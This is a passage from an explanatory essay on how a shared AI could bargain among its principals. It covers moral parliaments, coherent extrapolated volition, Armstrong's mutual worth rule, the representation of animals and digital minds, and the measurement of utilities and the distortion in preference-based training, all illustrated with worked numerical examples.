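Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. They showed the chatbots Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers with scores that people had assigned under deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, then asked them to score 20 more. The total squared error was 35% to 72% lower than when the same chatbots gave each answer a single score for all three theories. Some of that gain was inevitable, because one number can't match three different ones. The chatbots' separate scores still typically missed the human ones by about 0.2 to 0.25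 on a scale from 0 to 1, though current models might well do better than these, which date from around 2023. The chatbots didn't negotiate, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether such delegates would find good compromises.

### When the seats belong to people

Clatterbuck and colleagues use their parliament to represent a group of people instead of one person's uncertainty. Someone torn between two worldviews gets a delegate for each, and everyone else also gets two delegates, so that nobody gains influence by being unsure.

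This changes what a seat represents. In Kira's parliament, a view gets few seats because she thinks it is probably false, and if she is right, overruling it wrongs nobody. But a citizen whose worldview seems false to everyone else still has to live with the decision, so credence can't determine how many seats that citizen gets. Someone has to decide whether seats go to people, states or shareholders, and on what grounds.

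Fixed seats have another drawback when they are held by people instead of moral theories. They stop a theory from taking over because it assigns enormous stakes to a decision, but they also give no extra votes to a person whose life depends on one. She has to win support by conceding on other decisions, so she needs others to care about something she can concede.

Pretending to hold the draw won't work either. Newberry and Ord say that members of a real parliament would notice, at least over time, that the option with the most votes always won. A project run by several governments could create the same incentive to compromise only if it were willing to hold the draw. Software delegates might not be fooled for long if they can read the published rules.

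Unlike a theory, a person can also object to how a delegate represents her. The Rethink Priorities program calculates what a person ought to support from her stated values and the experts' estimates, but Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that she might support something else. She may have made a factual mistake that she would be glad to have corrected, or the program's weights may leave out something she cares about. Clatterbuck and colleagues leave open whether her own judgement or the inferred one should count in such cases.

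## Could the bargain be struck among what people would want on reflection?

A person whose wishes rest on a mistake may prefer an AI that acts on what she would want once she saw the mistake. Builders who think their own moral views may be mistaken can likewise give the AI a procedure for finding its goals instead of the goals themselves. Nick Bostrom called this indirect normativity in *Superintelligence* (2014).

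*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) sets out the best-known version. In its example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's extrapolated volition, which is what he would want if he knew more and had thought longer, is to have box B. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a superintelligent AI would predict what all of humanity would want if people were better informed, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had matured together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

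### What CEV does about conflict

CEV gives agreement more weight when more people share it, feel it strongly and have thought it through, so a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. The AI needs less agreement to rule out a few bad futures than to aim for one particular good one. If people's wishes prove too unpredictable, it should shut down safely instead of guessing.

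Yudkowsky also wanted to leave nobody a motive to fight over the starting design. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who fear making a mistake and ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building the same machine. The atheist would never agree to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that both sides could take. They might tell him to extrapolate what a wiser version of himself would want, and to include everyone else in the world. They accept the same advice themselves because they expect that everyone would embrace Islam on reflection.

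The argument works only for builders who fear that they are wrong, and Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether those builders would still have something to fight over. It also relies on each side expecting reflection to favour its own view. If the two views are incompatible, at least one side will be disappointed.

Coherence also covers only what people agree on. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account, gives the example of people who all want to stop an AI from turning them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone, which works because people can choose their own pizza. But Ana and Ben want the same computing hours. If both still want more of them on reflection, they agree only that the AI shouldn't waste any, and every value of x meets that condition.

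A large group may also agree on something terrible for a small one. Yudkowsky considered it a real possibility that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refused to build in a safeguard because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality. He did allow for a "Last Judge" who could review the outcome and switch the AI off. A bargain could protect the 20% without a judge, but only if the fallback when no agreement is reached leaves them something.

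### A parliament of reflective selves

Arbital suggests that Bostrom's parliament could handle the remaining conflicts if it represented people's extrapolated wishes instead of moral theories. People who care intensely about one issue could spend most of their influence on it. Vegans would then not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals, because few other people would gain much from harming animals.

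In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note accepting an objection by Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad for the other 99% as a good future is good. If bargaining fails and the fallback is random dictatorship, the expected value for the 99% is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would rather have nothing, so the minority can demand every resource in return for doing no harm.

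The minority's share depends on the bargaining rule and on how readily it would accept something else instead. Suppose each side's utility is proportional to its resources, and the Nash solution weights the two groups by population. If the minority values having everything for some harmless purpose as much as it values its hell, it gets 2% of the resources. If it values the harmless purpose a tenth as much, it gets 11%, and if a hundredth as much, it gets nearly everything. According to the note, no one should use this fallback. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes a different fix, which gives each person influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her.

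### Armstrong's solution

Armstrong (2013), in *Gains from trade*, proposed a rule that takes account of power. He sets each party's utility at 0 for its fallback and at 1 for what it would get if it controlled all the other party's decisions. The AI then maximises the sum. If U* and V* are the most that Ana and Ben could get with such control, it picks the policy with the largest

(u − u₀)/(U* − u₀) + (v − v₀)/(V* − v₀).

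The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution measures gains in a similar way but makes the fractions equal, whereas Armstrong's solution maximizes their total. He calls it the mutual worth bargaining solution because it depends on how much each party would value control over the other.

His example is a trade between a galactic republic and a slug that may own one leaf. The republic can gain at most a leaf and the slug can gain a galaxy, but each of these gains counts as 1. The sum therefore follows the republic's wishes almost entirely.

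For Ana and Ben, the rule reacts much more strongly to a change in the fallback than the Nash solution does.

| Fallback (Ana, Ben) | Ana's share, Armstrong | Ana's share, Nash |
|---|---|---|
| The AI stays off: 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| Ana has a small machine: 0.3, 0 | 0.878 | 0.767 |
| Ben has a machine: 0, 0.5 | 0 | 0.411 |

Ben's machine halves what he can gain, which doubles the weight of his utility and wins him the whole capacity.

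A party can even end up below its fallback. In a comment, Wei Dai describes Alice and Bob, who each own one unit of a resource. Alice values every unit equally, while Bob has little use for more than one. Control over Alice's unit would be worth 0.1 to Bob, so the rule multiplies his utility by ten and gives him 1.9 of the two units, leaving Alice with 90% less than she had. In Wei Dai's other example, both parties value the resource in proportion to its amount, and whoever starts with slightly more gets everything.

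Armstrong accepts that some parties will lose, because he thinks his rule gives parties a better result on average when they don't know what position they will be in. If Ana and Ben didn't know which of them they would be, and the AI stayed off without a deal, each would expect 0.625 under his rule and 0.618 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Wei Dai replies that this argument fails for someone who may meet either a slightly richer party or one with almost nothing, since she would risk everything to gain a little. Treutlein objects that a compromise should leave everyone better off, and that maximising a sum doesn't make a rule special, since every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum.

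People about to reflect may not know what they will come to want, so Armstrong's argument has some force here. But they do know how strong they are, and a government with the best chips has no reason to bargain as if it might turn out to be the weak party.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the people who could stop the project

In *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Mennen uses the theorem to argue that an AI which doesn't maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities may choose something that everyone thinks is worse than an available alternative. Reflection would remove one obstacle, the parties' different beliefs, because the AI could work out what everyone would want if they shared its more accurate estimates. It wouldn't determine the weights, which the theorem also leaves unspecified.

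A commenter on Mennen's post describes two agents, one who cares only about turning 90% of the universe into paperclips and one who wants the same for staples. Without the AI, they would fight, and each would have a 30% chance of winning. A coin toss gives each a 50% chance, but choosing either outcome outright leaves the other agent with nothing. To make neither worse off, the AI has to prefer the coin toss to both definite outcomes, which it can't do if it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities.

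Another participant would let such agents lose out. The commenter answers that this treats CEV as altruism, whereas people with the power to shut down the project will do so if they expect to lose from it. One reply is that some people can lose as long as nobody can predict who. But anyone who suspects they might lose has a reason to study the design, and to stop the project if they find that they would.

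### Parties who never meet

The people we would become on reflection exist only as the AI's predictions. If the AI can predict people's wishes well from detailed models of their minds, it doesn't need to trust what they report. This avoids the familiar problem of people lying about what they want. Armstrong argues in *lying in negotiations a maximally bad problem* that every bargaining solution is as vulnerable to lying as it could be.

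The fallback is harder to choose, because predicted selves can't walk out, build rival machines or go to war. Treutlein faces the same difficulty with agents in distant parts of the universe, who compromise without negotiating. The fallback could be the outcome if each agent pursued only its own aims, or the outcome if each chose what it would do without a deal so as to improve its bargaining position. Treutlein thinks coercion shouldn't matter when nobody makes an explicit threat, but leaves the choice open.

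A designer could give people's reflective selves the same fallbacks as the actual people. Ana's reflective self would then benefit from Ana's machines, even if on reflection she would think it wrong to profit from them. Alternatively, the designer could stipulate a fallback, as in a moral parliament. But the actual Ana can still refuse to build the AI, and she will judge the deal by her present wishes, so treating her present alternatives as an exit option is more realistic than ignoring them.

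### Reflection may leave less to trade

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that present agreement is a poor guide to agreement after reflection. Almost everyone now wants health, wealth and freedom, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once people have plenty of them, their ultimate aims matter more. Someone who values only pleasure might want lives of undifferentiated bliss, which someone who values satisfied preferences could regard as nearly worthless. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now may end up far apart as they reflect more.

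In the earlier example, the Nash solution was a compromise plan worth 0.7 to both Ana and Ben. If reflection makes them more particular, so that the compromise is worth only 0.3 to each, the Nash solution becomes a coin toss between their favourite plans.

Yudkowsky expects reflection to bring people closer, because many disagreements come from factual errors or poor reasoning. He adds that hatreds tend to cancel out because they have different targets, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up. A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* also doubts that a Catholic and a utilitarian who values only pleasure would still disagree after reflection. He thinks Catholicism is false and that the Catholic would give it up.

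Forethought accepts that better information would settle some disputes, but expects people with different starting points and ways of reflecting to reach different conclusions even if none of them makes a mistake. Nobody has been able to test either prediction. These differences don't always hurt trade, because they may leave people wanting different resources.

### Who chooses how people reflect?

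Suppose a year of study would leave Ben's utility curve as it is, but after ten years he would value every hour of computing equally. If the AI stays off when Ana and Ben fail to agree, the Nash solution gives Ana two-thirds of the capacity when the AI extrapolates one year ahead and half when it extrapolates ten. A designer can therefore favour Ana by choosing the shorter period, even if the bargaining formula is then applied impartially.

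Yudkowsky recognises that different starting definitions may lead to different results, each of which looks best by its own standard. He would let the programmers try a few definitions, varying only how far the AI extrapolates and the order in which it applies the steps, and looking only for a coherent answer. This makes it harder for them to play favourites. But a search for coherence selects for procedures that make people more alike, some of which may do so by wearing down minority views.

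The AI could instead extrapolate each person in several ways and give every version a seat. Ben's one-year and ten-year selves would both take part, so the result would depend less on any one procedure. Someone would still have to decide which versions to include and how many seats each should get.

### Before or after?

The timing of the bargain also matters. Ben gets more if he bargains after ten years of reflection, so Ana wants to sign at once, and Ben wants to wait if he can foresee the change.

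When neither Ana nor Ben can foresee how reflection will change them, both may gain by bargaining before they reflect. Suppose the AI has to make one decision that it can't split. Reflection will lead one of them, with even odds, to care about it intensely. Winning will then be worth 10 to that person and 1 to the other, and losing will be worth 0 to both. If they bargain after reflecting, the Nash solution is a coin toss, because it doesn't depend on the units of their utilities. In advance, each can expect 2.75 from this. If they bargain before reflecting, they can agree that whoever comes to care intensely will decide, which raises the expectation to 5 each. To accept this, Ana only has to compare what winning would be worth to her own possible future selves. She doesn't have to compare her welfare with Ben's.

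The person who ends up caring less would prefer the coin toss, so the AI has to hold both to the earlier agreement. Doing so is reasonable if they understood what they were insuring against, but less so if they find on reflection that the agreement rested on a moral error, because the AI would then be enforcing the kind of mistake that CEV was meant to avoid.

### Bargaining over the procedure

Present-day principals could bargain over how the AI should extrapolate and combine their wishes, then have it pursue whatever that procedure produces. Arbital compares the principals to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither wants to program the other's figure into an AI, and a figure halfway between would satisfy neither, but both can accept a method for finding the answer. Ana would struggle to persuade outsiders that the AI should extrapolate only her wishes, so she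 and Ben may settle on extrapolating everyone's.

Such a deal is easier to reach if the AI hasn't yet produced an answer or doesn't reveal it, and harder if the parties can already guess who will gain. A bargain over procedure also needs its own fallback in case the parties don't agree, so a party that would lose little by walking away still has an advantage.

Yudkowsky wanted people to compromise over ordinary rules but not over the rules for making rules, because a requirement to compromise is almost impossible to remove if removing it also takes a compromise. He preferred to let a sufficiently clear agreement replace the whole starting design. That would make early mistakes easier to correct, but a party that accepted the design because it guaranteed a compromise could lose that guarantee.

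The parties may also disagree about which bargaining rule is fair. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* suggests that a party should accept less than it considers its fair share only if the other side also gets less than what the first party considers fair for them. Suppose Ana considers the Nash split fair, which gives her a utility of 0.667 and Ben 0.577, while Ben favours the Kalai–Smorodinsky split, which gives them 0.618 each. Both could accept a deal worth just under 0.618 to Ana and just under 0.577 to Ben. The AI would leave about 5% of its capacity idle, but neither party would gain by insisting on a rule the other considers unfair.

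## Who speaks for those with nothing to bargain with?

Ana and Ben each have some bargaining power because neither can make the deal without the other. Many of those a shared AI would affect have none. Animals, small children and people not yet born can't refuse to sign. A stateless or very poor population can refuse, but the others may lose little by going ahead without it.

AI systems might be conscious yet not object to how people treat them. In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy a kind of servitude that might still be bad. They add that groups of people have often ended their own mistreatment by protesting and striking, which chickens can't do.

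### No seat, or a seat with a bad fallback

A party has a seat in the bargain if no agreement takes effect without its consent or its representative's. A party with a seat can still have a bad fallback.

Suppose the AI could also improve the lives of a flock of hens, and a share z of its capacity is worth z to them. Ana's utility is still her share x, and Ben's is the square root of his share y. If the talks fail, the AI stays off, which is worth 0 to Ana and Ben and d to the hens. If the hens have a seat, the Nash solution maximises

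x × √y × (z − d).

If they don't, the last factor disappears.

| Position of the hens | Ana's share | Ben's share | Hens' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seat | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Seat, fallback 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Seat, fallback −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Seat, fallback −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The hens get less capacity if their fallback is worse, but with a seat they always gain something from the agreement, because the product of the parties' gains is zero if any party gains nothing. If their fallback is below about −0.67, they get no capacity, but the agreement still raises them from that fallback to 0. Without a seat, they get nothing and have no protection from harm. If the AI found a plan slightly better for Ana and Ben and terrible for the hens, the two-party bargain would select it.

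The hens' representative needs a real veto. If Ana and Ben can go ahead when the representative refuses, failed talks lead to the split in the top row. Because that split is efficient, it is also what the parties would agree to, and the hens get nothing. A fallback based on a forecast of what would happen without a deal therefore can't protect the hens. Someone has to stipulate a fallback that Ana and Ben also want to avoid.

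### Gauthier and Nussbaum

The philosopher David Gauthier accepted this kind of exclusion in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He based morality on mutual advantage and concluded that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside it. In *Beyond the Social Contract*, Nussbaum (2004) quotes his contrast between old people, who earned their care by working earlier in life, and some disabled people, who need services that cost more than anything they could produce. He calls the second case an issue that "no one wants to face".

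Nussbaum's lectures, which she developed into the book *Frontiers of Justice*, describe Sesha, a woman in her twenties with cerebral palsy and severe cognitive disabilities. Sesha loves music and hugs her parents, but she will never talk or read and will always depend on others. If justice is a contract for mutual advantage among rough equals, the parties design society's basic institutions for one another and consider Sesha only afterwards. Nussbaum thinks this is true even of Rawls's theory, in which the parties choose principles without knowing their own position in society. The theory is impartial among those it includes, but it includes only people assumed to be roughly equal in power and ability.

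She adds that dependence is common, since people start life helpless and many end it that way. A contractarian can use this point, because anyone who expects to grow old has a selfish reason to support care for the old. But that reason doesn't extend to hens, or to Sesha, since the adults signing the contract know they weren't born with her disabilities.

Another contractarian reply is that the agreement is purely hypothetical. Eggers, in *Applied ethics A challenge to contractarianism*, notes that Gauthier and other modern contractarians have this kind of agreement in mind, so a being isn't excluded just because it can't consent. This solves the problem of hens being unable to speak, but it doesn't give Ana a reason to concede anything to them, because they would have nothing to offer her in a hypothetical agreement either.

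Silvers, in *Justice through Trust*, responds to Nussbaum by basing the contract on trust and trusteeship, so that it can include people whom a bargain would leave out. Silvers and Stein (2007), in *Disability and the Social Contract*, likewise argue that including disabled people requires an alternative to the idea that people cooperate mainly for their own advantage. These replies may save the social contract, but they give up bargaining's appeal to rivals, who can strike a bargain without any motive beyond their own gain.

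### Appointing representatives

A designer could give the hens a seat, but someone else would have to choose their delegate, and the hens couldn't instruct her or dismiss her for doing badly. If Ana and Ben choose her, both have a reason to pick someone who is easily satisfied, because giving the hens a seat with a fallback of 0 lowers Ana's utility from 0.67 to 0.40 and Ben's from 0.58 to 0.45. An animal charity would probably bargain harder, though it might use the seat for its own aims.

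The number of seats matters as much as who fills them. If the hens' gain enters the product with an exponent of 0.1 instead of 1, their share falls from 40% to about 6%. Giving every individual one seat would instead make humans a small minority, and few governments would agree to that. People slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, by Moorhouse and MacAskill's figure, which adds up to more than the human population every six weeks.

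Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), proposes including all sentient beings in coherent extrapolated volition, which in its standard form covers only humans now alive. A defender of the standard form can say that if animals ought to count, people would want them to count after reflection. Moret replies that nobody would accept this argument for an AI that extrapolated only men's wishes, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. He sees even less reason to trust reflection in the case of animals, given how people treat them on factory farms.

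Under Moret's proposal, the AI would take into account every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. It would model what each one would want if it understood more, without altering the animal itself. Moret admits that we have no idea what an extrapolated squirrel would want. He also considers the objection that predators might want to go on hunting, and expects their prey's wish not to suffer to count for far more. An animal's wish not to suffer seems a safer basis for giving it a seat than the values it might develop if it were much more intelligent.

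The hardest cases are beings that don't exist yet, especially digital minds, which may be easy to copy. If the AI had to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create huge numbers of minds with trivial wishes and satisfy those wishes. Moret avoids this by having the AI consult only the beings that exist when it acts. New beings get a say as soon as they exist, and the beings already included would know this when deciding whether to create more.

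This stops the AI from packing the assembly, but one of the parties to a bargain might do it. Suppose Ana creates nine minds that value her projects exactly as she does, and each gets a seat with the same weight as hers. The share of the capacity that her projects get under the Nash solution rises from 67% to 95%. The designer could prevent this by making anyone who creates a mind give it part of their own weight. But a mind whose creator had little weight would then be almost as badly protected as one with no seat.

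Moret doubts whether anyone should try to implement his proposal. An AI that valued digital minds might create vast numbers of them and then, through a small error, fail to recognise their suffering. People who want the AI to serve only humans might also oppose the plan, and the backlash could leave animals worse off than if nobody had tried.

### Relying on people who care

Animals may not need a seat if someone who has one cares about them. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) studies trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In its example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1% of her income to the poor. Each considers this a good deal, and it helps animals that took no part in it. Victoria could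 also pay people to become vegetarians.

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to digital beings. Even if most people care little about them, a minority who do care could trade for their better treatment, provided it takes few resources.

For example, suppose the AI runs digital workers, and only Ben cares about them. Treating them well would use 2% of the capacity and add 0.05 to his utility. The Nash solution then includes good treatment. Ben's share of the capacity drops from 33.3% to 30.8%, while Ana's rises from 66.7% to 67.2%. Ben gives up 2.5 percentage points, 2 for the workers and 0.5 to Ana, but his utility still rises from 0.577 to 0.605.

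The workers' own welfare doesn't enter this calculation. If good treatment were worth less than about 0.0175 to Ben, the AI would treat them badly however much they suffered. Because Ben cares about the workers, Ana could also threaten them when bargaining with him.

Ord takes the default to be whatever would happen without a trade. Victoria therefore has to give Paul something for ending a practice that she may think he had no right to in the first place. That may be the best she can do for animals now, but it is a poor reason to build the same default into an AI.

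### When many people care a little

Buying better treatment is harder when many people care but each cares only a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) examines goods that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Everyone who wants such a good benefits once it exists, so each would prefer that others pay for it.

In its main example, 10 billion people have $100 trillion between them. They can spend it on basic needs, on private projects such as simulations of themselves, or on a good that everyone values, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. Once her basic needs are met, each person values a dollar spent on her own project 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

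| Who decides | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When everyone coordinates, each dollar a person gives up comes with a dollar from each of the others, so the shared good gets $10 billion, enough to outweigh her much stronger preference for her own project.

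A bargain over a shared AI could provide this coordination, because the AI's policy binds all the parties at once. But it works only if enough people who share the concern take part. This example would need more than 5 billion of them, and a bargain between two people would fund nothing. The result also depends on how people's spending responds to price. Forethought notes that people today seem to give a fairly fixed fraction of their money to such causes, however much good it does, and coordination wouldn't change that fraction.

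Voluntary contracts are a weak substitute for taxation. If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, one refusal blocks it. If it needs 90% of people to sign, each person can refuse and hope that enough others will sign. With advanced technology, people might even alter themselves to stop caring about the good before anyone asks them to pay for it. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people.

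Parties to a computed bargain can also be tempted to leave the sacrifice to others. Suppose Ana and Ben each value good treatment of the digital workers at 0.05. If Ana admits this, she gets 65.6% of the capacity. If she convinces the designer that she doesn't care, she gets 67.2%, and Ben still gives up capacity to protect the workers. If both hide their concern, the workers go unprotected.

Bayle (2026) reports a similar problem in an experiment on resources shared between generations. The experiment compared generations where one person decided with generations where three people decided at the same time. When people within a generation failed to coordinate, they could leave later generations worse off even if they cared about the future.

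Successful coordination may still leave out the beings that most need help. If only humans take part, they may put resources into happy lives for minds like their own, even where other kinds of mind could flourish more on the same resources. People may also prefer to coordinate with a smaller group. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist who values benefits to her nation 100 times as much as the universal good does better by coordinating with a billion fellow nationalists than with all 10 billion people.

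### Protections before the bargain

A designer can instead remove the policies that treat outsiders worst before Ana and Ben start to bargain. If the rules reserve a tenth of the capacity for the hens, the Nash solution gives Ana 0.6 and Ben 0.3. The split is the same as when the hens had a seat and a fallback of −0.5, but now they don't need a delegate, and their share doesn't shrink if their lives without a deal get worse. A guaranteed minimum for each digital mind would also give Ana less reason to pack the assembly, since she would have to provide for every mind she created.

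The protection can make the designer's deal fail. If Ana could expect 0.64 from racing for the whole capacity, she would accept the 0.667 she gets without the rule but reject the 0.6 she gets with it. The hens would then depend on whoever won the race. A lower minimum might protect them better, because Ana would have less reason to leave.

Ana and Ben both do better without the rule, so their self-interest can't justify it. It needs a moral justification, such as Nussbaum's view that dignity doesn't depend on an idealised power of reasoning. Anyone who adds the rule therefore concedes that the bargain isn't the only standard for what the AI should do.

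Yudkowsky objects that safeguards impose the programmers' morality, and his objection applies to this rule too. But as Moret argues, designers can't let the AI decide whose interests count, because it needs an answer before it can extrapolate anyone's wishes. Leaving the hens out is also a moral decision. A designer who wants to impose as little as possible could start with a rule that people with very different views can accept, such as a ban on causing intense suffering for trivial benefits.

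Such a rule needs a way to add beings later, because evidence about which animals and AI systems can suffer may change. It also needs someone with the power to inspect what the AI does and to complain on behalf of the hens, since they can't report violations.

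## How could people's utilities be measured for the calculation?

So far, Ana's and Ben's utilities have been given as numbers, but a designer computing a bargain between real people has to measure theirs.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions require only each party's strengths of preference, on any scale. The egalitarian solution and the utilitarian sum also require a unit common to all parties. In every case, the designer must also estimate how much each party values the fallback, either to compute the bargain or to check that nobody would refuse the result.

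### The standard gamble

Health researchers have long measured utilities with the standard gamble. As YHEC's *Standard gamble* (2016) describes it, a person chooses between living in a certain state of health and taking a gamble that leads either to full health or to immediate death. The interviewer changes the chance of death until the person finds the two options equally good.

Suppose a shared AI could spend ten years on medical research, tutoring or climate research, and that it stays off if Ana and Ben fail to agree. The designer interviews Ana:

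1. She ranks medical research highest and having the AI off lowest. The designer sets these at 1 and 0.
2. She chooses between tutoring for certain and a lottery between medical research and having the AI off. If the chance of medical research is 50%, she chooses tutoring. At 90% she takes the lottery, and at 70% she doesn't mind which she gets.
3. Because she ranks lotteries by their average utility, tutoring must be worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 to her.
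4. The same questions about climate research lead to a figure of 0.4.

Ben then answers the same kinds of questions, with his own favourite at 1.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Tutoring | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Climate research | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |

Tutoring has the largest product, and no lottery between the policies has a larger one. Some error in Ana's figure for tutoring would not change the Nash solution, but if the figure fell below about 0.62, the solution would include some chance of medical research.

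### Why the answers may be wrong

Ana's 0.7 might mean that she likes tutoring nearly as much as medical research, or only that she hates to gamble. The Nash solution is the same in both cases, but a designer can't tell from her answer how much she cares about tutoring.

People also don't reliably rank lotteries by their average utility. They tend to give extra weight to guaranteed outcomes and to losses. Both habits would make Ana demand better odds before giving up a guaranteed policy, so her figure for tutoring would be too high.

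*QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) compared the standard gamble with the time trade-off, which asks people how much of their remaining life they would give up to spend the rest in full health. The two methods usually give different values for the same illness. Correcting for loss aversion, distorted probabilities and the changing value of extra years removed the differences for all three health states in the study. A designer could apply similar corrections, but would first have to measure each party's biases.

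Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, propose a method that needs no correction for probabilities. Suppose Ben's utility grows with the square root of his computing hours. The designer describes a coin toss that gives him 25 hours on heads and 9 on tails, then asks how many hours on heads would make a toss with only 4 on tails equally good. Ben says 36. The designer replaces the 25 with 36 and asks again, and Ben says 49. Going from 25 to 36 hours must therefore be worth as much to him as going from 36 to 49, since each step makes up for the same loss on tails. This holds however much weight he gives to heads, as long as he gives it the same weight both times. The method takes a few more questions, and it suits outcomes that come in amounts, such as hours.

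None of these methods helps if Ana has no settled view about ten years of AI tutoring. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, review evidence that people answer survey questions without having an opinion, or make up a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They also removed the people whose answers were most inconsistent from two data sets of the kind developers use for training. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful then flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

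Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding answers that show no real preference, or giving them less weight. That may be sensible for training data, but in a bargain it could leave someone unrepresented. A principal with confused views about AI policy is still affected by the result, so it seems better to help them form a view than to drop their answers.

Some people also refuse certain trade-offs. Suppose a fourth policy would have the AI do something that Ana's religion forbids, and she won't accept even a tiny chance of it. If the designer puts this policy at the bottom of her scale, she will turn down every lottery that includes it. Tutoring and climate research then both get a value of 1, although she prefers tutoring. The designer could remove the forbidden policy before the bargain, but this gives Ana a veto. Ben then has a reason to pretend that his own dislikes are sacred too, which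 would add deliberate misreporting to the honest errors.

### Errors in the fallback

The fallback can be the hardest outcome to value, because it may be something nobody has experienced. Software doesn't remove this difficulty. The model in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, for example, takes each party's fallback as an input.

Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing computing capacity again, and Ben's fallback is a machine worth 0.5 to him. The Nash solution gives Ana 41.1% of the capacity. If the interview overestimates the machine's value at 0.55, her share falls to 37.7%, and at 0.6 to 34.2%. Even a small error changes the division of capacity, though it might not change the choice between three separate policies.

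The shift can be much larger if the fallback is a disaster. In the earlier example, a war would harm Ana and Ben each by ten times the value of the whole capacity, and Ana got 74%. If the designer overestimates Ben's loss by half, Ana gets 87%. Few people could estimate the harm of such a war accurately enough to rule out an error that large.

### What AI developers collect

Developers of language models rarely ask about gambles. They mostly ask people which of two answers is better, then fit a reward to each answer using the Bradley–Terry model. This model assumes that the probability of choosing answer A over answer B is

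1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards. If someone picks A 73% of the time, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and if she picks it 88% of the time, the difference is 2. The fit therefore infers the strength of her preference from how consistently she chooses.

This could work for one person if her choices varied in exactly this way and she compared the same answers many times. But data sets typically contain just one comparison of any two answers, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. How consistently people prefer an answer can also be a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake or one without dangerous medical advice, so the model treats the two improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method based only on such choices can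 always find the AI model that a developer likes best, even when there is just one set of preferences.

Pooling different people's choices loses more information. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the rewards, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative. A Borda count gives the same ranking, which favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some people badly need.

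For example, suppose 20% of people value answer A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. People choose the answer they value more 99% of the time when the difference is 1, but only 62% of the time when it is 0.1. A then wins about half of the comparisons (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 ≈ 0.50). The pooled data look as if everyone were indifferent between the two answers, although A is worth 0.20 on average and B only 0.08.

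### How much welfare can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use examples of this kind to prove how badly a training method can do. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

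(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. Here utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. In the example above β is 5, so the limit is about 2.5, and even the best method might achieve only 40% of the possible average utility. At β = 10 the limit is 5. It rises because people who always pick their favourite reveal nothing about how strongly they prefer it.

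Nash learning from human feedback, the training method related to maximal lotteries, reaches this limit exactly. Ordinary RLHF does worse, with distortion of at most the square of the limit (about 6.4 at β = 5) if training can move the model any distance from the original. In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Collecting more comparisons per person doesn't improve the worst case for either method, because neither uses information about which answers came from the same person.

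These are worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare ordinary training loses. They also concern the average, while a bargain has to work for each party. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the whole population but not groups within it. It examines whether a model that can see users' settings and history could offer the same guarantee to several overlapping groups at once.

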